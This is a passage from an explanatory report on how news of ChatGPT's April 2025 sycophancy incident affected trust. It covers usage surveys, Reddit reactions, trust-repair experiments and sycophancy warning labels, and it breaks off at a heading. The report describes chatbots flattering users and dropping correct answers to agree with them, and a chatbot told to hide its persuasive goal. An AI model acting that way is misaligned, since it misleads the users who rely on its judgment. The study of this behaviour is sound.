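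Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Even so, 911 participants who guessed its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though about half as strongly as 222 others expected this of a human. They also lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the experiment is about how people reason, and newer models still make some mistakes that humans would not.

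A field experiment came closer to what people see on social media. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot, had given other people useless answers. Half the participants saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a human might. The others saw stranger misunderstandings, which parents had rated as equally useless. In Dreyfuss and Raux's hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is a reasonable error, and an answer about baby food is an unreasonable one.

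| | Reasonable errors | Unreasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot after the experiment | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The unreasonable errors also reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. Dewey answers most questions well, so many of those who declined to use it probably missed useful advice. The figures for later use are uncertain because they amount to about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. But few other experiments have recorded whether people later used a real chatbot after seeing it fail someone else.

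Failures on easy tasks had little extra effect on bids in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, perhaps because participants also saw the tool succeed. The parents saw only failures, and people who followed the screenshots in April 2025 saw mostly failures.

A humanlike manner seems to encourage projection. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly assigned math problems to a human or an AI and learned the results. The best policy was to use humans for the problems that people find easy and the AI for those that people find hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the experimenters presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", the shares were 73% and 15%.

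Projection could mislead people about flattery in particular. A friend who praises a dreadful idea is either dishonest or a poor judge, so it is wise to doubt the friend's other opinions. A chatbot may praise the same idea and still do a tax calculation correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research by Vafa and colleagues which found that people predict well from one task to another when judging a human, but poorly when judging a language model. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the same research found that people do not generalize to every subject, since they drew conclusions from mathematics about physics but not about literature.

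### When one chatbot's failure is evidence about others

Transference is reasonable to the extent that AI systems share the cause of the failure. Let *c* be the probability that whatever caused a fault in one chatbot is also present in another, and *b* the probability that the other chatbot has the fault for some separate reason. Someone who learns of the first chatbot's fault should expect the second to have it with probability

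*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

If *b* is 10%, the answer is 19% when *c* is 10% and 91% when *c* is 90%. The government algorithms that Longoni and colleagues described are probably closer to the 19% case, because agencies build their own or buy them from different contractors.

*c* is high for ordinary sycophancy. Companies train their chatbots on similar text with similar methods, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that every model they examined tended to favor the user. A person who read about ChatGPT and concluded that other companies' chatbots also favor their users would have been right. *c* is lower for the extravagant praise of April 2025, because OpenAI traced it to a particular combination of changes in one update.

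News that chatbots tend to side with their users is a reason to discount their agreement, but a much weaker reason to doubt their translations. Someone who gave up chatbot advice altogether because of the news would probably make somewhat more errors, since even the mildly sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reduced people's errors.

People can also extend too little of their distrust to other AI products. A user who leaves ChatGPT because it flatters, then trusts a rival because it has had no scandal, is treating a widespread fault as one company's problem.

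### Chatbot use after April 2025

Chatbot use kept growing after the incident. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The share using ChatGPT was 44%, up from 34% in a survey that ended on 2 March 2025, about eight weeks before the update.

Pew's earlier surveys asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, while its 2026 survey asked whether they ever use it. The older wording also counted people who had tried it once and given up, so the change seems more likely to understate growth than to overstate it.

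The full report, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), also tracks the share of adults who told Pew they believed they interacted with AI at least several times a day. That share rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update, and to 36% in February 2026. The question covers AI of every kind, but the answers show no sign of a sudden drop.

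Figures for ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide suggest the same thing. They come from OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and CTV News.

| Date | Weekly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI |
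| July 2025 | over 700 million | United Nations University |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | CTV News |
| Mid-2026 | nearly 1 billion | The Next Web |

ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the few months that included the incident. OpenAI has since reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that the number has passed a billion.

### Why growth does not show that trust survived

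These totals don't measure how many people left. If 25 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users (5%) had quit and 225 million new ones had joined, the July total would still have been 700 million.

They also don't show how fast ChatGPT would have grown without the bad publicity. Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025) reports that a million people signed up in one hour on 31 March, presumably to try the new image generator that OpenAI had just opened to free users. Chatbots were also becoming better known. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about them rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

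Slower growth would be just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, and CTV News mentions increased competition. It would be wrong to blame the delay on distrust from an incident more than a year earlier, particularly since OpenAI expected January and February 2026 to be its best months ever for new subscribers.

Comparing ChatGPT with rival chatbots would help account for new features and growing awareness of AI, which affect the rivals too. But it would understate the effect of the news because of transference, in which distrust of one chatbot spreads to others. Suppose the news reduced ChatGPT's growth by ten percentage points and its rivals' by six. A researcher who used the rivals as a baseline would find an effect of only four points.

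The number of people who use chatbots, even if counted perfectly, is a poor measure of how much they rely on them. A person who opens ChatGPT every day may check each answer more carefully than before, or may use it only to shorten emails. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. People could become warier of medical and emotional advice, where flattery can do the most harm, without using chatbots less overall.

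### Steady distrust of AI companies

In August 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew asked about trust more directly, with a question on how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues report the full results.

| Confidence in companies | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% |
| Some | 24% | 25% |
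| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

In both years, 59% had little or no confidence. The number of chatbot users grew by about half between them, so people were willing to start using chatbots without gaining confidence in the companies that make them.

The total held steady while the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center, the share with little or no confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The ChatGPT flattery incident is unlikely to have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats. Politics probably influenced the answers more, and it could have hidden a small effect of the incident.

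The two surveys were eighteen months apart, so trust could also have fallen in May 2025 and recovered by the autumn. And the question is about companies' responsibility, which people may judge separately from whether to believe a chatbot. For example, a person may think that OpenAI behaves recklessly and still believe what ChatGPT says about a recipe.

A majority of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew that possible inaccuracy was a reason, although the most common major reason was lack of interest, at about 60%. Pew did not list flattery as an option, so nonusers who had been put off by the events of April 2025 might have chosen inaccuracy or none of the listed reasons.

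### What ChatGPT users wrote on Reddit

Reddit posts show more closely what people do once they recognize flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, along with about 140,000 comments, from r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members. They sorted the posts and comments into themes, and paraphrased the comments they published so that nobody could trace them.

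Some users recognized flattery by its stock phrases, such as calling a question "perfect" or "fantastic". Others ran tests that could expose unwarranted agreement even when ChatGPT's tone was neutral. One user with a startup gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were weak, and it supported every one. Another pretended to be a different person to see how the answers would change. Users also asked the same question in several ways, and lost trust when ChatGPT's position changed with the wording.

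Many users compared ChatGPT with search engines, books or rival chatbots, and some reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. Such comparisons can reveal real differences, but casual tests can mislead. The user with the startup moved to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and was impressed when it called an offensive joke rude, but a chatbot that objects to a joke may still give in to a user who is wrong about a fact. Another user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, although OpenAI had withdrawn the April update because it flattered users.

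About 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or settings meant to reduce sycophancy. Some people instructed ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, while others stopped revealing which answer they hoped for. One user gave the example of asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, instead of saying that bananas had made them feel unwell and asking about allergies. The neutral question gives ChatGPT less to agree with but also leaves out the symptom, which a good adviser would most need to know.

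Other users skipped over the compliments, which does not prevent stance adaptation. A few stopped discussing personal matters with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks, which is closer to the selective distrust that the evidence supports. One person, who had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, was crushed to learn how little the praise meant and gave the project up.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior, roughly as much as expressed serious concern. People who were isolated, or were dealing with trauma or depression, valued being able to talk without being judged. Some said ChatGPT had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Such support is not always sycophantic, since a person describing real abuse may deserve to hear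 that they are right.

This attachment helps explain why some users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. A commenter who described themselves as a mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for acknowledging a struggling person's progress, which they said was different from empty praise. Others complained when ChatGPT seemed cold. Publicity about flattery is unlikely to drive such users away, because they already know about the behavior and value it.

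The posts cannot show how common any of these reactions was. Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public, and people who abandoned ChatGPT in April had little reason to post on a ChatGPT forum months later. The percentages come from counting words, and the 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which must have brought in many unrelated posts. The collection also starts in July, so it has no posts from before the incident for comparison.

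### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown news of a sycophancy incident to randomly chosen people and then measured whether they followed a chatbot's advice. Longoni and colleagues randomized the news but asked about expectations and intentions. Dreyfuss and Raux recorded later use of a chatbot, but the failures in their study were misunderstood questions, and every participant saw some. The closest experiment on sycophancy itself, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), randomized a notice above the chat. The notice changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Unlike news, the notice appeared during the conversation and contained no example of the chatbot flattering someone.

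Researchers could give some participants a real report about ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, others a report about a chatbot's factual errors, and the rest an unrelated article. Everyone would then answer questions alone, and again with advice from either ChatGPT or a rival. The group with the unrelated article would provide the baseline that Longoni and colleagues lacked, and the answers given with the rival's help would show whether distrust of ChatGPT spreads to other chatbots. If the advice varied in whether it was right and whether it agreed with the participant's first answer, the results would also show whether the news had made people better at judging advice or only more distrustful. Repeating the test with the same people a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

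## Apologies, explanations and promises after a failure

News of a failure often includes a response from whoever is responsible. Within a week of finishing the April 2025 update, OpenAI withdrew it and published two accounts of what went wrong. Such a response is an attempt at trust repair, which is anything the party at fault says or does to restore trust.

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four verbal tactics for repairing trust. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects blame, an explanation gives the reasons for the failure, and a promise commits the party responsible to doing better. That party can also show that the fault is gone.

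People often combine apologies, explanations and promises. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six things an apology may contain: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages.

### Incompetence and dishonesty

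The best response may depend on whether people see the failure as a competence violation, caused by inability, or an integrity violation, caused by dishonesty or a bad motive. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told an applicant that former colleagues had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and half heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

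The students rated her on seven-point scales. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated her just before and after the accusation, without hearing her response.

| Accusation and rating | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: her integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Ignorance: likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
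| Dishonesty: her integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Dishonesty: likelihood of hiring her | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Apologizing for ignorance brought ratings of the job candidate's integrity back to where they had started. Apologizing for dishonesty barely raised them, and denying it worked much better. For hiring, denial had a clear advantage after the accusation of dishonesty, but the advantage of apologizing for ignorance was small enough to be due to chance.

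Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people infer from a single act. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to do better is believable. But people assume that honest people do not cheat, so they take one act of cheating as strong evidence of bad character. Later good behavior does little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them. Someone who apologizes for cheating therefore confirms that they cheated and gains little by promising to reform.

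In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board on whether the accusation was true. When the board found the applicant guilty of dishonesty, the students' likelihood of hiring her averaged 4.07 if she had apologized and 2.82 if she had denied it. When it found her guilty of ignorance, the averages were almost the same, at 4.21 and 2.85. When it cleared her of dishonesty, the average was 4.38 if she had apologized and 5.67 if she had denied it.

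Kim and colleagues worry that false denials go nearly unpunished, since students rated the integrity of an applicant guilty of dishonesty about equally low whether she had confessed (2.63) or falsely denied it (2.72). But on the hiring question, which came closest to a real decision, she scored 1.25 points lower if she had lied. OpenAI was in a similar position to the guilty applicant because anyone could read the screenshots. A denial would probably have hurt it, whatever people thought of its motives.

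Silence is also risky. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that someone who says nothing neither disputes their guilt nor offers hope of improvement, and two experiments supported this. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 people on an organization's response to an ethical failure. An apology gained trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but a drawback of apologizing partly offset this gain.

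The students in the 2004 experiments had never dealt with the applicant and lost nothing from her mistake. They reported their trust and intentions soon after watching a video, so the results do not show how long repaired trust lasts or how people behave afterward.

### Robots that keep making mistakes

Esterwood built a virtual warehouse for his experiments, where a person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot picks a box, and the person checks its serial number against a screen. The team loses time and points for a wrong box. In one experiment with 240 people, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), the robot made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

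None of the four tactics fully restored people's ratings of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether a tactic worked at first and then lost its effect. In a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake, the tactics made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

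A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a robot's attempt to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in an interview for Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025).

Denial worked better for the accountant than for the warehouse robots, probably because people had watched the robots make the mistakes and knew the denials were false. The evidence on denial is mixed, though. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation after both kinds of violation. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denial restored trust in a robot, as did justifying the mistake or promising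 to improve.

That experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about questionnaires. Participants' behavior in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default robot voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. Few trust-repair studies observe what people do. One exception, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), simulated an emergency in a building. Fewer people followed a robot out when it had tried to repair trust after a violation than when it had tried during the violation.

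### The effect of announcing an update

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested trust-repair messages from an AI without a body. In the study, 300 people judged a simulated AI's image labels. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so people could easily spot a wrong label. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals, such as the markhor.

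The AI was right about 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Just before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise, an announcement that the AI's model had changed for the better, or no message. The researchers added a six-second pause to make the announcement convincing.

Stated trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after the run of errors. The table compares final trust among people who saw a message with final trust among those who saw none. These figures are derived from the differences that Pareek and colleagues published.

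| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Only the update announcement differed significantly from no message. Pareek and colleagues call the apology "substantially effective", and it did work better than denial, but its advantage over no message could be due to chance. With just 30 people per message in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

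After the update announcement, participants trusted the AI more than they had before the errors, although its accuracy had only returned to its earlier level. One participant was "no longer as suspicious of it intentionally providing incorrect answers". The AI improved equally for everyone in this experiment, and only the announcement differed, whereas *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, describes model updates as showing that a system has actually improved.

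Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with each label, but they compared the messages only on stated trust. It is unclear whether the announcement also made people accept more wrong labels. The survey took a median of 14 minutes, so the effect on trust may have been brief.

The agreement data show that people were more likely to accept an AI's label for an unfamiliar image, which they could not check, if it had just labeled a familiar one correctly. The odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high. Similarly, someone who tests a repaired chatbot with an absurd business plan and sees it object may become more willing to believe its praise for a contract they do not understand.

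### Recovery without a message

People can also regain trust in a system by watching it do well again, though this can be slow. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave people 60 questions that a simulated AI had answered. Each answer came with the AI's stated confidence, which was usually higher when the answer was right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

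After ten ordinary questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers that the AI gave with 70 to 100% stated confidence. The AI then returned to normal, and nobody apologized for the errors or explained them.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet soon afterward | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments correct soon afterward | Judgments correct after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
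| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

People who saw the AI give five confidently wrong answers became nearly as good at judging it as people who saw none, but their bets stayed low. A single such answer did not significantly lower bets. People earned an average of 5.3 cents a question without any confidently wrong answers, 4.0 after five and 2.9 after nine. They lost money by not adjusting to the AI's recovery, since it was as good as it had been before the errors.

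Bets with real money measure reliance more closely than a questionnaire does. But participants bet on their own judgment of the AI, so a low bet could reflect doubt about themselves as well as the AI. The experiment shows that confidence can stay low for dozens of questions, but sessions took less than seven minutes on average, so the effect over months is unknown.

### When a chatbot apologizes

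Research on apologies from chatbots like ChatGPT has mostly measured which ones people prefer. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot after a user pointed out its mistake. People generally preferred explanations, but they disagreed about the best response when the chatbot had made something up, known as a hallucination. Some found the replies too long. The study measured preferences and did not test a response without an apology, so it does not show whether any of the apologies restored trust or changed reliance.

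Apologies are especially unreliable from a sycophantic chatbot. In the example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 apologized while replacing a correct answer about rice production with a wrong one. According to research cited in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, AI agents that take responsibility for errors can gain trust by seeming honest. A user who took GPT-4's apology as a sign of honesty could therefore have trusted the model more for giving in to them.

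### Whether flattery is an error or a choice

People could blame the flattery of April 2025 on a training mistake, which would make it a competence violation. They could also see it as a company's attempt to keep users coming back, which would make it a violation of both integrity and what Esterwood calls benevolence, acting for others without a conflicting motive such as profit. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that research on robots had not yet explicitly examined violations of benevolence.

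In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared two explanations for a failure in a simulated military mission. Participants followed a human or robot partner who was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when the partner blamed an error, but only the ability rating recovered when it said it had made a choice. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

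OpenAI said it had made an error in training the model and had chosen to release the update despite its testers' doubts. That choice resembles the partner's decision to take the faster route. If the result applies to companies, OpenAI's explanation may have restored confidence in its engineers more than in its priorities.

Readers may also blame the chatbot and its maker for different things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer, and trust in competence from trust in alignment, roughly the belief that the assistant or developer acts in the user's interest. Someone could see ChatGPT as a badly trained machine and OpenAI as a company that puts growth first. A technical fix would address their complaint about ChatGPT but not the one about OpenAI.

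A company that made a training error can explain the fault, apologize and show that the new version behaves better. If a company wanted flattery because it kept people using the product, a candid apology would confirm the bad motive, and a promise of honesty would be hard to believe. That company would have to change what it rewards, in a way that outsiders can check. Kim and colleagues mention new rules and oversight committees as possible responses by organizations but did not test them.

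The facts of a failure often do not determine which kind of violation people see. In the accountant experiment, the faulty tax return was the same in both versions, and only the description of the accountant's motive changed. A company therefore has reason to describe a failure as incompetence even when that is only part of the truth.

### The tactics in OpenAI's posts

OpenAI's two posts relied mainly on explanation, admission of responsibility and promises.

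| What OpenAI wrote or did | Tactic |
|---|---|
| Said it had focused too much on short-term feedback | Explanation |
| Described how several changes had together weakened a safeguard against sycophancy | Explanation |
| Called the release "the wrong call" and said that interpreting user feedback was its responsibility | Admission of responsibility, one part of an apology |
| Admitted "communication errors", including release notes with too little information | Admission of responsibility |
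| Wrote that the model had validated doubts and fueled anger "in ways that were not intended" | Denial of bad intent |
| Said it would test for sycophancy, block releases over problems with behavior, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations | Promise |
| Restored an earlier version of GPT-4o | Demonstrated change, in part |

OpenAI admitted a failure of competence and denied bad intent, the combination that did best in the first accountant experiment. Its account may still be true. But if evidence later showed that the company had knowingly let its model flatter users to increase use, its position would be closer to that of the applicant whom the board found guilty after a denial.

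In the longer post, OpenAI explained and promised a great deal but did not say it was sorry. In an experiment by Kox and Kerstholt, trust in an AI agent recovered significantly only when its apology expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also explained itself. People may expect different things from a company than from an agent working beside them. OpenAI also offered nothing in the post to people who had acted on bad advice. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective repair, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again.

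OpenAI's promises to improve could reduce trust further if its models fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which trust fell more when a robot failed again after promising to improve than when it had said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites a similar result and warns against promising too much. A promise to test for sycophancy is easier to keep than a promise to eliminate it, because the company has more control over its tests than over what the model says in every conversation. But readers may not notice the difference and may see the next flattering update as a broken promise.

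The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that the company had addressed the problem on its news site at all. He was delighted with the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He valued its detail about how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and called the new precautions sensible. He still criticized the company for letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its hands-on testers.

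Willison's change of opinion fits the finding that people prefer explanations, but he is only one reader, and an unusually well-informed one. He was also judging the posts, not saying how much he trusted ChatGPT. Most users probably read neither post, and those who did would have needed some technical knowledge to judge whether a weakened reward signal was a plausible cause.

### When trust recovers and the system does not

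Repairing trust does harm if people end up trusting the system more than it deserves. OpenAI's rollback removed the worst flattery, but the restored version came from the period when Altman was already calling the model too sycophantic. Anyone who took the rollback to mean that ChatGPT now gave impartial opinions would have been wrong.

An apology should restore little trust if companies that have not fixed the fault are almost as likely to apologize as those that have. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that a company has fixed a fault. If 90% of companies that had fixed it would apologize, and 80% of those that had not would do the same, an apology should raise the reader's estimate only to 53%. An independent test would be stronger evidence if 90% of repaired systems would pass it, compared with 20% of unrepaired ones. A pass should then raise the estimate from 50%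 to 82%.

Update announcements are also easy to make, yet one restored trust completely in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. Participants were right to believe it, because the AI's accuracy did return to 80%. The experiment did not include the same announcement with an AI that kept getting 80% of its answers wrong. Participants would have caught that AI's errors on cats and circles, but they had no way to catch them on the invented shapes. Chatbot users likewise cannot tell whether praise is deserved when they cannot judge the quality of the work themselves.

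## Warning users that a chatbot may flatter them

Apologies and update announcements come after a failure, and many users probably never read them. A sycophancy warning, a notice that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, can appear during the conversation, while users are deciding how much to believe. It is also easy to add because the developer does not have to change the model. Experiments from 2026 show that these warnings can lower people's opinion of a chatbot, but it is less clear whether they reduce its influence.

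### Three banners and a control group

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. To take part, people had to recognize their own experience in one of four situations, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in another person's business. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

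Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. A control group saw no banner, and another group saw only a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human. The sycophancy warning read in part, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The longest banner repeated this warning and added that such behavior harms relationships and well-being.

The table compares each group with the control group, using Cohen's *d*. Moral trust is close to what earlier studies called integrity, and performance trust is close to ability. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

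| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Sense of being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
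| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount. An effect of −0.18 means that a random person who saw the warning would have less moral trust than a random person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

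Neither warning significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. They point out that flattery from other people also works on those who know it is insincere.

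Some of the results on trust are borderline. With about 650 people per group, an effect of 0.11 should have a *p*-value near 0.05, the usual limit for significance. The paper reports 0.049 for the shorter warning's effect on performance trust but 0.011 for the longer warning's effect of the same size, which is hard to explain.

### How much benefit the study rules out

Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. They would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference to an outcome only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. They tested two sycophancy warnings on two measures of influence. Of the four resulting intervals, only the one for the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends excluded a benefit of 0.15. The other three included benefits as large as 0.17 to 0.20, so those results are inconclusive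 by the study's own standard.

The contrast between trust and influence is also weaker than it looks. The longer warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same and each is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.

Combining the two warnings gives a more precise estimate. If the groups were equal in size, warned participants felt less in the right than unwarned ones (difference about −0.085, interval −0.18 to 0.01) and were slightly more willing to make amends (difference about 0.025, interval −0.07 to 0.12). Warnings may have made people slightly less sure they were right, but they probably did little to make people apologize or change.

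Even the largest benefit within these intervals would be modest. In the earlier live chats by Cheng and colleagues, people felt 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a critical one. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would remove 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than half of that difference.

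Even a perfectly effective warning might not remove all of a flattering chatbot's influence. Someone who learns to ignore the chatbot's approval keeps their original opinion, but still hasn't heard the criticism a better chatbot would have offered. The warning experiment had no group that talked to a critical chatbot or to none at all, so it cannot show how much influence there was to remove.

The experiment also cannot show how a warning affects trust in a candid chatbot, because every participant talked to a sycophantic one. Lower trust was justified in that case, but the same banner above a more candid chatbot might make people ignore useful criticism.

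### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

A different kind of notice clearly reduced a chatbot's influence in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot. Participants read that the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy. Only some were also told that it had been instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal.

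Some participants saw no notice. Others saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, first on a card and then in a banner throughout the chat. A final group saw the same label, and their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Everyone rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

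| Notice | Average shift towards the campaign's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the study ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

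The label gave people little new information. In every group, 98 to 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels also failed to make written policy messages less persuasive.

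Participants who read the instructions, by contrast, learned something new. They argued more against the chatbot's claims and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign but were not significantly angrier. They did not leave early, but everyone had to complete two rounds, whereas people approached by a real campaign could ignore it. About half of the persuasive effect remained even though these participants knew exactly what the chatbot had been told to do.

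A more general warning can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which chatbots mostly argued against the participant's position. Some participants first read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some were also told which position the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference.

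Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48% across the two experiments. However, the average reduction was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The averages probably weight the two studies differently, so the claim that warnings halve persuasion is uncertain.

### Why agreement may be harder to discount

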